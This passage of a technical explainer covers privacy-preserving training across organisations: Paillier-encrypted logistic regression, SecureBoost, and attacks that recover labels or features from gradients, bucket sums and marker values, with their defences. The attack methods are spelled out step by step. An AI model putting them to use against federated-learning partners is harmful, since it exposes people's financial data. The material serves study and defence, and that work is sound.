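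log(1 + e^(−ys)) ≈ log 2 − ½ys + ⅛s².

The label disappears from the last term because y² = 1. The gradient for a batch is then the average of

(¼θ·x_i − ½y_i) x_i

over the customers in it. The number in brackets is the customer's residual. It is the sum of a part that the bank knows and a part that the retailer knows, so they can add the parts under encryption. Each company then multiplies the encrypted residuals by its own unencrypted features.

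The approximation is good for small scores. With a label of 1 and a score of 0.2, the approximate residual is −0.45 and the exact residual is −0.4502. With a score of 3, the approximate residual is 0.25 instead of −0.05, so training lowers the score towards 2 even though the prediction was right. Scaling all features to a similar range keeps most scores small.

More terms would not help much. The third-order term is zero, and adding the fourth makes the function fall without limit for large scores, so it has no minimum. A sixth-order version would take a lot of computation under encryption, and in simple experiments the extra terms gave no significant gain. On nine public data sets, the second-order version came within 1.8 percentage points of ordinary logistic regression.

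Minimising the approximate loss is the same as fitting labels of 2 and −2 by least squares. The companies could therefore solve one set of linear equations, as in ridge regression, but they would first have to multiply each of the bank's features by each of the retailer's for every customer. Hardy and colleagues use gradient steps instead.

### One training step

Suppose a batch contains two customers, Cara and Dan, who are on both companies' lists.

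| Customer | Bank's feature | Retailer's features | Label (bank only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 (defaulted) |
| Dan | 1 | 3 and 1 | −1 (repaid) |

The current coefficients are 0.1 for the bank's feature and −0.2 and 0.1 for the retailer's. A step then runs as follows:

1. The coordinator sends the coefficients to the bank.
2. The bank takes a quarter of its part of each score and subtracts half the label. This gives ¼ × 0.2 − ½ = −0.45 for Cara and ¼ × 0.1 + ½ = 0.525 for Dan. It multiplies each customer's encrypted mask by this number and sends the results to the retailer, along with the coefficients and the row numbers.
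3. The retailer's parts of the scores are 0 and −0.5. It multiplies a quarter of each by the encrypted mask and adds the results, which gives the encrypted residuals [−0.45] and [0.4].
4. The retailer multiplies the residuals by its features and adds them up. Its two sums are [−0.45 × 1 + 0.4 × 3] = [0.75] and [−0.45 × 2 + 0.4 × 1] = [−0.5]. It sends the sums and the residuals to the bank.
5. The bank does the same with its own feature, which gives [−0.45 × 2 + 0.4 × 1] = [−0.5], and sends all three sums to the coordinator.
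6. The coordinator decrypts the sums, divides them by the batch size and updates the coefficients.

A customer without a match has a mask of 0, so any value the companies multiply by the mask becomes 0 and the customer has no effect on the gradient.

The bank must rerandomise its ciphertexts in the second step. The retailer also has the encrypted mask, which the bank multiplies by either −½ or ½ in the first round of training, when all coefficients are zero. Without rerandomisation, the retailer could try both and learn the label. Hardy and colleagues build rerandomisation into their definition of multiplication.

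The coordinator decrypts the unblinded gradient, and all three parties see the coefficients. Hardy and colleagues do not regard the gradient or the coefficients as private. *Distributed machine learning and partially homomorphic encryption (part 1)* (2017), which demonstrates python-paillier with three hospitals, similarly assumes that the decrypted total reveals nothing sensitive about individuals.

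### Accuracy, speed and matching errors

Hardy and colleagues tested the whole system on about 160,000 records from a public credit-scoring competition. They split the features between two parties and added invented names and addresses, some with typing errors or gaps. In three versions of the data, the parties had 100%, 66% or 33% of their customers in common. The matching step linked about 1% of customers wrongly.

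Accuracy was 88.5% to 88.7% in every version, within 0.1 points of ordinary logistic regression on perfectly matched data. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model that always predicted the most common label would score 93%. The AUC, the probability that a random case from one class gets a higher score than a random case from the other, is more useful. It was about 80%, the same as without encryption. The test did not measure how much the second party's features improved the model.

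A wrong link pairs one customer with another's shopping data. It does less harm if both customers have the same label. Labels affect the approximate gradient only through the sum of y_i x_i, which doesn't change when two customers with the same label swap data. Hardy and colleagues recommend that matching methods focus on avoiding links between customers with different labels.

They also prove that the coefficients approach those from perfectly matched data as the number of customers grows. The proof requires the number of matching errors to stay below roughly the square root of the number of customers, unless each error changes a record only slightly. A constant error rate of 1% exceeds that limit once there are more than 10,000 customers, so the experiment gives more reason than the theorem to expect that matching errors do little harm.

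With a 1,024-bit key and 16 processor cores per party, one pass through several million rows took hours. Hardy and colleagues estimate that encryption made training about a hundred times slower. For a million customers, 100 features and batches of 100, the parties send about a gigabyte of ciphertexts per pass. A 2,048-bit key would double that amount.

### Recovering labels from a gradient

Hardy and colleagues point out that the gradient can expose a label if only one customer in a batch has a match. The gradient is then that customer's features multiplied by a single residual, whose sign reveals the label. They suggest choosing batches large enough to make this unlikely. A batch of 100 has at most one match about 74% of the time if the companies share 1% of their customers, but practically never if they share a third.

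The gradient can reveal far more than this. The retailer knows its own features, so each number in its gradient gives it a linear equation in the residuals. In the first round of training, when all coefficients are zero, the retailer's summed gradient for Cara and Dan is (1, −0.5). Writing c and d for their residuals, it has

1c + 3d = 1
2c + 1d = −0.5.

The solution is c = −0.5 and d = 0.5. Since the scores are zero, each residual is minus half the label, so Cara's label is 1 and Dan's is −1. Without decrypting anything, the retailer has learned that Cara defaulted.

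The equations have a single solution when the batch has no more customers than the retailer has independent features, meaning features that are not weighted sums of the others. A solution also exposes the mask, because customers without a match have a residual of zero. The sign of the residual always gives the label with the exact sigmoid, and it does so with the Taylor approximation as long as the score is between −2 and 2.

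In Hardy and colleagues' design, the retailer can then recover the bank's features, because it also sees the bank's coefficients. In the training step above, it finds that Cara's residual is −0.45. It knows that her label is 1, so her score must be 0.2. The retailer's own features contribute 0 to that score, so the bank's feature contributes 0.2, and dividing by its coefficient of 0.1 gives 2, the correct value. If the bank has ten features, the retailer needs equations from about ten passes through the data.

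Blinding the gradient before decryption would keep the coordinator from reading it, but the retailer would still remove the blinding from its own part and solve the same equations.

### Giving the bank the key

The companies can do without a coordinator if the bank holds the private key. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2019) describe such a protocol in *Parallel Distributed Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning without Third-Party Coordinator*. The retailer sends the bank its parts of the scores, 0 for Cara and −0.5 for Dan, without encrypting them. The bank adds its own parts to get scores of 0.2 and −0.4. It can apply the exact sigmoid to these, so the protocol needs no Taylor approximation. The bank then subtracts the predicted probabilities from the labels, 1 for Cara and 0 for Dan, and gets residuals of 0.450 and −0.401.

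The bank encrypts the residuals and sends them to the retailer, which computes its encrypted gradient and blinds it. The bank decrypts the blinded gradient and returns it, and the retailer removes the blinding. The bank computes its own gradient without encryption.

This protocol needs fewer ciphertexts than the one with a coordinator, and it has no third party that could collude with either company. But the bank now sees part of every score. If the retailer has 20 features and the companies use the same batches in every pass, after 20 passes the bank has 20 different weighted sums of each customer's features. It doesn't know the weights, but if it knows what 20 suitable customers in a batch bought, it can solve for the weights and then for the features of everyone else in that batch.

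The labels are no safer than before, because the retailer still receives its gradient. Yang and colleagues note that the retailer can solve for the residuals when it has at least as many features as there are records. He, Du and colleagues argue in *Secure Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning* that doing without a coordinator gives better security. This removes one party that could collude, but Yang and colleagues' protocol shows that it does not protect the labels by itself.

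Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned this observation into an attack in *Residue-based Label Protection Mechanisms in Vertical Logistic Regression*. They argue that the condition is realistic because many companies have thousands of features and prefer small batches. They report no success rates, but the attacker recovers every label in the batch whenever the equations have only one solution. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes another analysis of vertical logistic regression that reached the same condition on batch size.

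### Attacks on larger batches

A batch with more customers than features can still reveal its labels to the retailer. In the first round, every matched customer's residual is −½ or ½, so a batch of 20 matched customers has about a million possible sets of labels. The retailer can try them all, and if a feature has enough decimal places, probably only one set will fit the gradient.

Drawing new batches for every pass also helps the attacker. Suppose the bank contributes only labels, the retailer has 20 features and each batch has 100 customers. The retailer knows the scores, so the labels are the only unknowns, and they stay the same throughout training. Each pass provides one equation for every five customers, so after five or six passes the retailer can solve for all the labels. Hardy and colleagues use the same batches in the same order on every pass, which avoids this problem.

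Neural networks are even more exposed because they have many more parameters, and each parameter's gradient gives the attacker more information. In *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose parties exchange only encrypted values and receive only their own decrypted gradients. They proved that the attacker can recover every label in a batch if the batch is no larger than the number of independent features entering the last layer of the attacker's part of the network.

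For larger batches, they used a version of gradient inversion in which the attacker reconstructs the labels and the other party's outputs instead of the input records. In the tests, each party held half of every image. The table gives the share of labels the attack recovered.

| Data set | Classes | Batch of 128 | Batch of 512 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.7% | 93.4% | 89.3% |
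| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 99.9% | 96.9% | 92.2% |

Jiang and colleagues' attack needs only the gradient from the first round. The attacker sorts its own records into as many clusters as there are labels and tries each assignment of labels to clusters. For each assignment, it computes the gradient its own model would produce and compares its direction with that of the real gradient. With two labels, there are only two assignments. A faster version handles many labels by splitting the problem into pairs.

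Jiang and colleagues report that, without any known labels, the attack was 50% to 90% more accurate than earlier ones, and that adding noise to gradients or compressing them did little to stop it. But the attack can be no more accurate than the clustering it relies on. Clustering methods can sort handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy and the photographs in CIFAR-10 with 79%. People who default on loans may not form a distinct group in a retailer's data, in which case the attack would fail.

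A dishonest retailer can also change labels. In Hardy and colleagues' protocol, changing a label from 1 to −1 adds exactly 1 to the residual. The retailer can therefore add an encrypted 1 to Cara's residual and train the model as if she had repaid her loan. Liu and colleagues used a related method to plant a backdoor, which makes a network give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern. Their attacker needed to know only a few examples with the label it wanted. It replaced the encrypted gradients for inputs containing the pattern with those for the known examples. In some tests, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time while the network's ordinary accuracy stayed high.

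### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to make each batch much larger than the number of features and to keep the same customers in it on every pass. Larger batches also reduce traffic, because the parties send fewer gradients. In the example with a million customers, raising the batch size from 100 to 1,000 cuts the traffic for a pass from about 1 gigabyte to 0.56. But it also cuts the number of updates from 10,000 to 1,000, so training may need more passes. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that larger batches offer little protection for neural networks.

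Tan and colleagues tested two other approaches on Yang and colleagues' protocol. In the first, the bank adds random noise to the residuals and sends them unencrypted, which makes this approach fast. In the second, the bank hides the batch in a longer list of customers and sends an encrypted zero for each extra one. The retailer can't tell which customers are in the batch, so it has more unknowns than equations. The zeros don't change the gradient, so they don't affect accuracy.

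| Data set | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise, ε = 10 | Accuracy with noise, ε = 1 | Time, ordinary encryption | Time, noise | Time, hidden batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.4% | 94.7% | 92.1% | 9 min | 4 s | 16 min |
| Handwritten digits | 91.1% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 40 min | 6 s | 69 min |
| Census income | 82.7% | 82.1% | 80.9% | 21 h | 1.7 min | 36 h |
| Credit | 85.6% | 85.5% | 82.8% | 25 h | 23 min | 32 h |

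The noise satisfies differential privacy with the given ε in each training round. At ε = 10, it reduces accuracy only slightly but barely protects the labels. In the first round, each true residual is either −0.5 or 0.5, and the noise changes its sign only about 4% of the time, so the retailer can guess about 96% of the first batch's labels correctly from the noisy residuals. At ε = 1, it would guess only 61% correctly, but it receives a new noisy residual for each customer on every pass and can combine them to improve its guesses.

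Hiding the batch works only if the list is long enough. To find the real customers, the retailer can try every subset of the list, since a wrong one will almost never fit all the equations. The list in the credit experiment had only 15 customers, so by Tan and colleagues' formula the search would take about two million steps, which an ordinary computer could easily do. With the 90 customers in the census experiment, it would take more than 10³⁰ steps.

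Liu and colleagues propose training on disguised labels. The bank uses a small neural network to turn each label into a mixture; "dog" might become half dog and half cat. A second network turns the model's predictions back into real labels. With more than two classes, this blocked their attack and reduced accuracy less than adding noise or dropping small gradients did.

A more thorough solution is to never show the retailer its gradient. The Taylor approximation makes this possible with Paillier alone if the companies already know which customers they share. The coordinator encrypts the coefficients, and each company multiplies them by its own features to get its part of the encrypted scores. The companies then compute the encrypted gradient as before and subtract it from the encrypted coefficients. Multiplying the coefficients by the features under encryption roughly doubles the work.

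The fixed-point scale also grows by about three factors per step, two for the features and one for the learning rate. With a 2,048-bit modulus and a scale of 2^40, training can run for about 16 steps before the coordinator has to scale the blinded coefficients back down. This method can't use Hardy and colleagues' encrypted mask, because the companies would have to multiply it by encrypted scores. Wang and Wu (2024), in *A Study of Secure Algorithms for Vertical Federated Learning*, also train entirely on encrypted data.

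Alternatively, the companies can keep the gradient in secret shares. To do this in Yang and colleagues' protocol, the bank would only have to keep the blinded gradient instead of returning it. The companies can then hold the coefficients in shares too, and update them without revealing their values. The retailer no longer knows its own coefficients, so the companies need an extra encrypted dot product for each customer to compute the next scores.

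*EVA-S2PLoR* (2025) trains logistic regression on shares without a coordinator or the Taylor approximation. If the bank's part of a score is a and the retailer's is b, the sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(−a) · e^(−b)). Each company computes its own exponential, and a two-party protocol multiplies them and gives each company a share of the product. One company adds 1 to its share, and a second protocol turns the shares into shares of the reciprocal. For Cara, a = 0.2 and b = 0, so the result is 1/(1 + 0.819 × 1) = 0.550, but neither company sees it.

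Even these methods don't fully protect the labels if the retailer receives its coefficients after training. It can then compute its part of each customer's score, which is itself evidence about the label. With a few known labels, it can also train a small model to turn these partial scores into predictions, an attack known as model completion. *LADSG* (2025) notes that attackers in earlier work used as little as 0.08% of the training labels. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the attack predicted 62% of the labels correctly with one labelled image per class, and 72% with 12 per class. Disguising the labels did not stop it, because the attacker could learn how its partial results relate to the real labels. Keeping the final coefficients in shares as well would prevent the retailer from doing this, but the companies would then have to cooperate on every prediction.

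## Training boosted trees across organisations: SecureBoost

Logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight, so it can miss thresholds and combinations of features. A decision tree handles these with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a customer spends less than €100 a month. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf that holds a number. A boosted-tree model adds up the numbers from many small trees, and each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Lenders often assess credit risk with XGBoost, a popular program for training such models.

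In *SecureBoost*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2019) adapted XGBoost for organisations that hold different features of the same people. Several of the researchers worked at WeBank, which includes the system in its FATE framework. In the example of the bank and the retailer, the bank holds both the labels and the private key, so the two companies need no coordinator.

### How a tree chooses its questions

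The numbers that customer i has collected from the trees so far add up to a score, and the sigmoid turns this score into a predicted probability p_i. The label y_i is 1 if the customer defaulted and 0 otherwise. To build the next tree, XGBoost needs two numbers for each customer, the first and second derivatives of the logistic error with respect to the score:

g_i = p_i − y_i and h_i = p_i(1 − p_i).

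The first is the prediction error, and has nothing to do with the g in Paillier's public key.

A question splits the customers at a node of the tree into a left and a right group. If G_L and H_L are the sums of g_i and h_i on the left, G_R and H_R the sums on the right, and G and H the sums for the whole node, the gain from the split is

½ [G_L²/(H_L + ρ) + G_R²/(H_R + ρ) − G²/(H + ρ)] − γ.

XGBoost picks the split with the largest gain. The constant ρ keeps the values in the leaves small, much like the penalty in ridge regression, and γ is a fixed amount subtracted from each split's gain to discourage splits with little benefit. When the tree stops growing, each leaf's value is −G/(H + ρ).

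Trying every possible threshold would take too long, so each company sorts the values of each feature into buckets, for example 32 with about the same number of customers in each, and considers only the boundaries between buckets. To compare these splits, the bank needs only the sums of g_i and h_i in each bucket.

### The protocol

The companies first match their customers, as they would for logistic regression. They then build each tree as follows:

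1. The bank computes g_i and h_i for every customer, encrypts them and sends them to the retailer.
2. For each of its features, the retailer adds up the encrypted values in each bucket and sends the encrypted sums to the bank.
3. The bank decrypts the sums and computes the gain of every split, including splits on its own features.
4. If the best split belongs to the retailer, the bank sends back its number. The retailer looks up the feature and threshold, stores them in a private table, and tells the bank which customers go left.
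5. The companies repeat steps 2 to 4 for each new node until the tree reaches its maximum depth. The bank then computes the numbers in the leaves and updates its predictions.

Suppose the companies have four customers in common. Before the first tree, every predicted probability is 0.5.

| Customer | Label (bank) | g | h | Monthly spending (retailer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 1 (defaulted) | −0.5 | 0.25 | €50 |
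| Dan | 0 (repaid) | 0.5 | 0.25 | €300 |
| Ella | 1 (defaulted) | −0.5 | 0.25 | €80 |
| Finn | 0 (repaid) | 0.5 | 0.25 | €400 |

The retailer uses two buckets, below and above €100. Cara and Ella are in the first, so it multiplies their ciphertexts to get [−0.5 − 0.5] = [−1] and [0.25 + 0.25] = [0.5]. For Dan and Finn, it gets [1] and [0.5]. With ρ = 1 and γ = 0, the bank computes a gain of

½ [1/1.5 + 1/1.5 − 0/2] = 0.667.

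If the bank's own best split separates Cara from the other three, its gain is only 0.171, so the bank chooses the retailer's split, which it knows only by a number, such as split 1. The leaves have the values 0.667 and −0.667, which raise the predicted probability of default to 66% for Cara and Ella and lower it to 34% for Dan and Finn. The bank computes new derivatives from these probabilities and encrypts them for the next tree.

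Trees suit Paillier encryption because the retailer only has to add encrypted values. Squaring and dividing happen after decryption. The bank computes the sigmoid on its own unencrypted data, so the companies don't need the Taylor approximation that Hardy and colleagues used for logistic regression. The fixed-point scale doesn't grow, because nobody multiplies the encrypted values. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with the same settings, SecureBoost builds the same trees as XGBoost would on the combined data. Rounding in the fixed-point encoding could change a split only if two gains were almost equal.

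### Making a prediction

After training, the bank knows the shape of each tree and the numbers in its leaves, but only the retailer knows the questions at its own nodes. The companies therefore have to cooperate to score a new customer.

Cheng and colleagues give an example with three organisations. The first has the labels and knows that a customer's monthly bill is 4,367. The first node tests whether the bill is below 5,000, which it is, so the customer goes left. The next node belongs to the third organisation, which knows the customer's credit limit. The first organisation sends the node's number to the third, which replies "left" or "right". This continues until the customer reaches a leaf.

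These messages need no homomorphic encryption, but the first organisation learns one fact about the customer from each answer, without learning which feature it concerns. The other organisations learn which of their nodes the customer reached.

Following the trees one at a time would be slow, since a hundred trees with three levels can require 300 queries. According to FATE's release notes (*RELEASE*), version 1.5 limited the number of message rounds to the depth of one tree, which made predictions from a 100-tree model 32 times as fast.

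### Accuracy and speed

Cheng and colleagues tested SecureBoost on two public credit data sets, with the features split between two parties. On 150,000 records with 10 features, it reached an accuracy of 93.5% and an AUC of 0.846. On 30,000 records with 25 features, its accuracy was 81.8% and its AUC was 0.770. On the larger set, the first tree alone had an accuracy of 93.0% but an AUC of only 0.700. On the smaller set, the error fell at about the same rate during training as with XGBoost.

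Training time grew roughly in proportion to tree depth and also rose with the number of records and features. But these tests used a 512-bit key, which is far too short to be secure. Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos (2020), in *Mitigating Leakage in Federated Learning with Trusted Hardware*, used a 2,048-bit key on a four-core machine. Training on 100,000 records took 1,697 seconds and generated 307 megabytes of traffic. That traffic is only enough to send every customer's two ciphertexts three times, so a model with a hundred trees would take far longer.

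Most of the computation goes into adding up the buckets. At every level of a tree, the retailer adds each customer's two ciphertexts to a bucket for each feature. With a million customers, 2,000 features and trees five levels deep, that comes to 20 billion encrypted additions per tree.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *SecureBoost+*, reduced this number by three quarters with two changes. The first is to pack each customer's g and h into one ciphertext. Since g can be negative, the bank first adds 1 to it. With a scale of 100 and four digits per value, Cara's −0.5 and 0.25 become 0050 and 0025, which the bank encrypts as 00500025. Ella's values are the same, so the sum for their bucket is 01000050. The bank reads this as 1.00 and 0.50, then subtracts 1 from the g total for each of the two customers to get −1 and 0.5. The retailer sends the number of customers in each bucket unencrypted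 so that the bank knows how much to subtract.

The second change is to compute sums only for the smaller side of each split. Every customer at a node goes either left or right, so the sums for the two sides add up to the node's sums, which the retailer has already computed. If a node with 1,000 customers splits into groups of 200 and 800, the retailer computes the sums for the group of 200 and subtracts them, under encryption, from the node's sums to get those for the group of 800. This at least halves the additions below the first level.

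The retailer also packs several bucket sums into one ciphertext before sending them. For a million customers, each pair of sums needs 147 bits, so six pairs fit in one ciphertext with a 1,024-bit key. Together with the packing of g and h, this reduces encryption, decryption and traffic by 78% in the example with 2,000 features.

The table compares *SecureBoost+* with the original system, using Paillier with a 1,024-bit key. The AUC figures are for the training data.

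| Data set | Records | Features | Reduction in time per tree | AUC, XGBoost | AUC, SecureBoost | AUC, SecureBoost+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 150,000 | 10 | 84.9% | 0.872 | 0.874 | 0.873 |
| SUSY (physics) | 5 million | 18 | 83.5% | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| Higgs (physics) | 11 million | 28 | 86.4% | 0.808 | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| Epsilon | 400,000 | 2,000 | 95.5% | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.894 |

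*SecureBoost+* was thus 6 to 22 times as fast, partly because of the changes to the encryption. It also trained each tree on 30% of the customers, mainly those with the largest errors, and skipped values of zero. The sampling alone would make the additions about three times as fast.

Chen and colleagues also let the companies take turns building whole trees from their own features. This reduced the time by a further 37% to 51% and lowered the AUC by at most 0.005. For problems with many classes, they replaced the usual separate trees for each class with trees that each handle all the classes. On a set of street-number photographs with ten classes, 47 such trees were as accurate as 250 ordinary ones and took 36% less time to build.

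FATE adopted these methods in versions 1.5 to 1.8. The *SecureBoost+* tests also covered a faster cipher called Iterative Affine, but FATE disabled it in version 1.7.1. FATE's *Hetero SecureBoost* now lists Paillier and Okamoto–Uchiyama as the available schemes.

WeBank's researchers present credit scoring as a main use for SecureBoost, but both papers report tests on public data, not results from a working credit business. Chen and colleagues write that, in their practical experience, the original system's performance was "still not satisfying".

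### What the retailer can learn about the labels

The retailer can't decrypt g_i or h_i, but it has to know which customers are at each node in order to add up their values. A good tree puts customers with the same label together. In the example, the retailer sees Cara and Ella on one side and Dan and Finn on the other. If it already knows that Cara defaulted, it can guess that Ella did too.

Cheng and colleagues point out this leak and also show that the number w in a leaf of the first tree reveals what share of the leaf's customers defaulted. The share is 0.5 + w/4 if every prediction starts at 0.5 and the leaf has enough customers for ρ to make little difference. In a leaf where w is 1, for example, 75% of the customers defaulted. The bank should therefore keep the numbers in the leaves to itself. Version 1.4.3 of FATE fixed a bug that had sent them to the other party.

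To reduce the leak, Cheng and colleagues propose a variant in which the bank builds the first tree from its own features alone. The retailer joins from the second tree on, when the derivatives depend on the remaining errors as well as the labels. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.842 on the larger data set and from 0.770 to 0.768 on the smaller one.

The evidence that the variant protects the labels is weaker. Cheng and colleagues measure the leak by leaf purity, the share of a leaf's customers who have its most common label. They report an average purity of 0.81 for the first tree and 0.67 for the second on the larger data set, and conclude that the second tree is safe. But about 93% of the customers in that data set share a label, so the average purity of any tree must be at least 0.93. The published figures could be correct only for a different mix of customers, such as a sample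 with equal numbers of each label.

Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Label Leakage in Tree-Based Vertical Federated Learning*, turned the leak into an attack called ID2Graph. It has three steps:

1. The retailer links every pair of customers who share a leaf, and gives more weight to links from earlier trees. It can see only the leaves below its own splits.
2. It uses a standard algorithm to find communities, which are groups with many links inside them and few to other groups.
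3. It sorts its customers into as many clusters as there are labels, based on their communities and its own features.

The table shows how well the clusters matched the true labels in models with five trees when each party had half the features. A score of 0 means the clusters reveal nothing about the labels, and 1 means a perfect match.

| Data set | Classes | Retailer's features alone | With ID2Graph |
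|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Phishing websites | 2 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Body postures | 5 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Motor faults | 11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

Deeper trees usually leaked more, until the leaves contained too few customers to form useful groups. The attack doesn't reveal which cluster has which label, but the retailer could usually work that out from a few customers whose labels it already knows.

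Takahashi and colleagues also propose a defence in which the bank hides nodes that would reveal too much. It compares the share q_c of each label c at a node with that label's share p_c among all customers, and lets the retailer see the node only if

Σ q_c log(q_c/p_c) ≤ ξ,

where the bank chooses the limit ξ. It applies the same test to the customers outside the node. Suppose 7% of all customers defaulted and ξ is 0.5. A node with 30% defaulters scores 0.24, so the retailer may see it. One with 50% scores 0.67, so the bank builds that part of the tree alone.

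In most of the tests, this defence gave a better balance of accuracy and protection than training the first tree alone. With ξ = 0.5, it also reduced the number of ciphertexts by about a third, because the retailer helped with fewer nodes. However, the limit applies to each node separately, so a retailer that combines many nodes may learn more than would be expected from ξ.

### What the bank can learn about the retailer's features

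The bank needs only the best split, but it decrypts the sums for every bucket of every feature. Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos show how these sums can reveal the order of the retailer's records. Suppose three customers have first derivatives of −1, 0.6 and 0.2, and the retailer puts each customer in a separate bucket for one feature. If the sum for the lowest bucket is 0.2, the third customer must have the smallest value of that feature. If the sum for the two lowest buckets is −0.8, the first customer must come next, because 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

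Once the bank knows the order, it can estimate the values from public statistics. In tests on 150,000 credit records, an attacker who knew roughly how ages and salaries were distributed guessed 78% of the ages to within two years and 81% of the salaries to within $1,000. An attacker who knew only the lowest and highest values did much worse.

In a bucket with thousands of customers, many groups could produce the same sum, so the bank would struggle to tell who is in it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, solve this by adding "magic numbers" to the values that the bank encrypts. In a simple version, the bank adds 1,000 to Cara's first derivative, 10,000 to Dan's, 100,000 to Ella's and 1,000,000 to Finn's. If a bucket sum is 100,999, the bucket must contain Cara and Ella, because their magic numbers add up to 101,000 and their derivatives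 to −1. The bank then subtracts the magic numbers and continues training as usual.

The retailer can't see the markers because they are encrypted. A 2,048-bit plaintext has room for about 1,900 binary markers, so each tree could let this version place about 1,900 customers in the right bucket of every feature. A zero-knowledge proof that every derivative lies in its normal range would prevent such large markers, but the bank could still hide some markers in the derivatives' last digits.

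Weng and colleagues, most of whom worked at WeBank's competitor Ant Group, tested their attack on FATE. During the training of a single tree, the attack recovered the order of the customers between buckets with 100% accuracy. A model trained on the stolen order was as accurate as one trained on the original data, so the bank could have done without the retailer.

*SecureBoost+* shuffles the retailer's splits and gives them random numbers. This hides which feature each split belongs to, but not who is in a bucket if the customers have markers. The bank also learns how many customers are on each side of every split, which helps it put the splits on one feature back in order.

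### Hiding the bucket sums

Cheng and colleagues suggested using secure multi-party computation to compare the gains, so that the bank would learn only the best split from each company. They warned that this would make training much slower.

Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos use a secure enclave on the bank's computer instead. The bank adds a random number to each derivative and sends the results to the retailer. The retailer adds up the masked values in each bucket and encrypts the sums for the enclave, which removes the random numbers and returns only the best split to the bank. This also makes Paillier unnecessary. On 100,000 records, training took 323 seconds instead of 1,697 and transferred 33 megabytes instead of 307. But the companies have to trust the hardware, and the retailer still sees which customers share a node, so ID2Graph would still work.

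NVIDIA's *Federated Learning for XGBoost* describes a version that encrypts the derivatives, but acknowledges that the party with the labels can still see the bucket sums. NVIDIA's *Security for Data Privacy in Federated Learning with CUDA-Accelerated Homomorphic Encryption* reports that this kind of training runs 4.6 to 36 times as fast with the company's Paillier implementation for graphics processors as with other companies' software on ordinary processors. The faster implementation still leaves the bucket sums visible to the party with the labels.

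Ant Group's open-source framework SecretFlow includes SecureBoost and can train the first tree on the label holder's data alone. SecretFlow's *Vertically Federated XGB (SecureBoost)* warns that SecureBoost is "not a provably secure algorithm" and recommends a version based on secret shares when security matters. SecureBoost needs more computing power than that version but is much faster on slow networks.

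Researchers have continued to develop both approaches. *Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (2024) tunes SecureBoost's settings, such as the number and depth of trees, to find the best trade-offs between accuracy, training efficiency and leakage. Squirrel (2023) and SiGBDT (2024) train boosted trees with secure two-party computation, and *Guard-GBDT* (2025) uses approximations to make private training more efficient.

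FATE has also had ordinary security flaws. *CVE-2026-14621* (2026), published in July by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a flaw in the part of FATE that passes messages between organisations. In versions up to 2.2.0, a remote attacker could cause data to reach the wrong session. INCIBE rated the severity low because the attack is difficult, but instructions for it were already public and FATE's developers had not yet accepted a proposed fix.

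## How long Paillier keys can be trusted

Anyone who factors the modulus n can compute the private key and decrypt every ciphertext ever made with the matching public key. An eavesdropper would have to record those ciphertexts first, but another party in a Paillier protocol receives many of them anyway. When a bank and a retailer use SecureBoost to predict defaults, for example, the retailer receives an encrypted gradient g_i for every customer. If the retailer keeps the ciphertexts from the first tree and can factor the bank's modulus in 2040, it can decrypt each gradient, which is either −0.5 or 0.5, and learn who defaulted.

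### Breaking the scheme without factoring

An attacker may not need to factor n. Paillier arranged four problems in a chain, in which each is no harder than the next:

1. Recognise n-th powers modulo n², which are the encryptions of zero.
2. Find the message in any ciphertext.
3. Find n-th roots modulo n, which means recovering y from y^n mod n.
4. Factor n.

The ciphertext 88 from the first section, which encrypts 4 with n = 35 and r = 2, illustrates the steps. Somebody who factors 35 can compute that λ is 12. The inverse of 35 modulo 12 is 11, so raising a number to the power 11 undoes raising it to the power 35. For example, 2^35 is 18 modulo 35, and 18^11 is 2. Anyone who can factor n can therefore compute n-th roots.

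Anyone who can compute these roots can also decrypt messages. Modulo 35, the factor g^m = 1 + 35m is 1, so the ciphertext 88 reduces to r^35, which is 18. The 35th root of 18 is 2, so r is 2. Dividing 88 by 2^35 modulo 1,225 leaves 141 = 1 + 4 × 35, so the message is 4. Anyone who can decrypt messages can also recognise an encryption of zero by decrypting it.

Finding n-th roots modulo n is the same as breaking RSA with modulus n and public exponent n. A Paillier key is therefore at most as strong as an RSA key with those values, and it may be weaker. Nobody has proved that any of the steps also works in the other direction. Paillier had "serious doubts" that they do, except possibly the step between the first two problems.

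A method that solved only the first problem would let an attacker check guesses. That would be enough to read the labels in SecureBoost, because g_i has only two possible values before the first tree. A single gradient in BatchCrypt's 16-bit encoding would take up to 131,071 guesses, which is also easy. But BatchCrypt packs about 100 gradients into each ciphertext, so the attacker would have to guess them all at once.

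In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin says people have studied factoring for about 350 years. Cryptographers have studied Paillier's problem for only 27 years.

### The factoring records of 2026

In 1991, RSA Security published a list of numbers, each the product of two large secret primes, and offered prizes for factoring them. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, factored one of them, the 862-bit RSA-260, on 3 September 2026. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Lu mentioned only "good old paper and pencil", presumably as a joke. The previous record was the 829-bit RSA-250, factored in 2020. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor it, expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computing and called the feat "certainly feasible".

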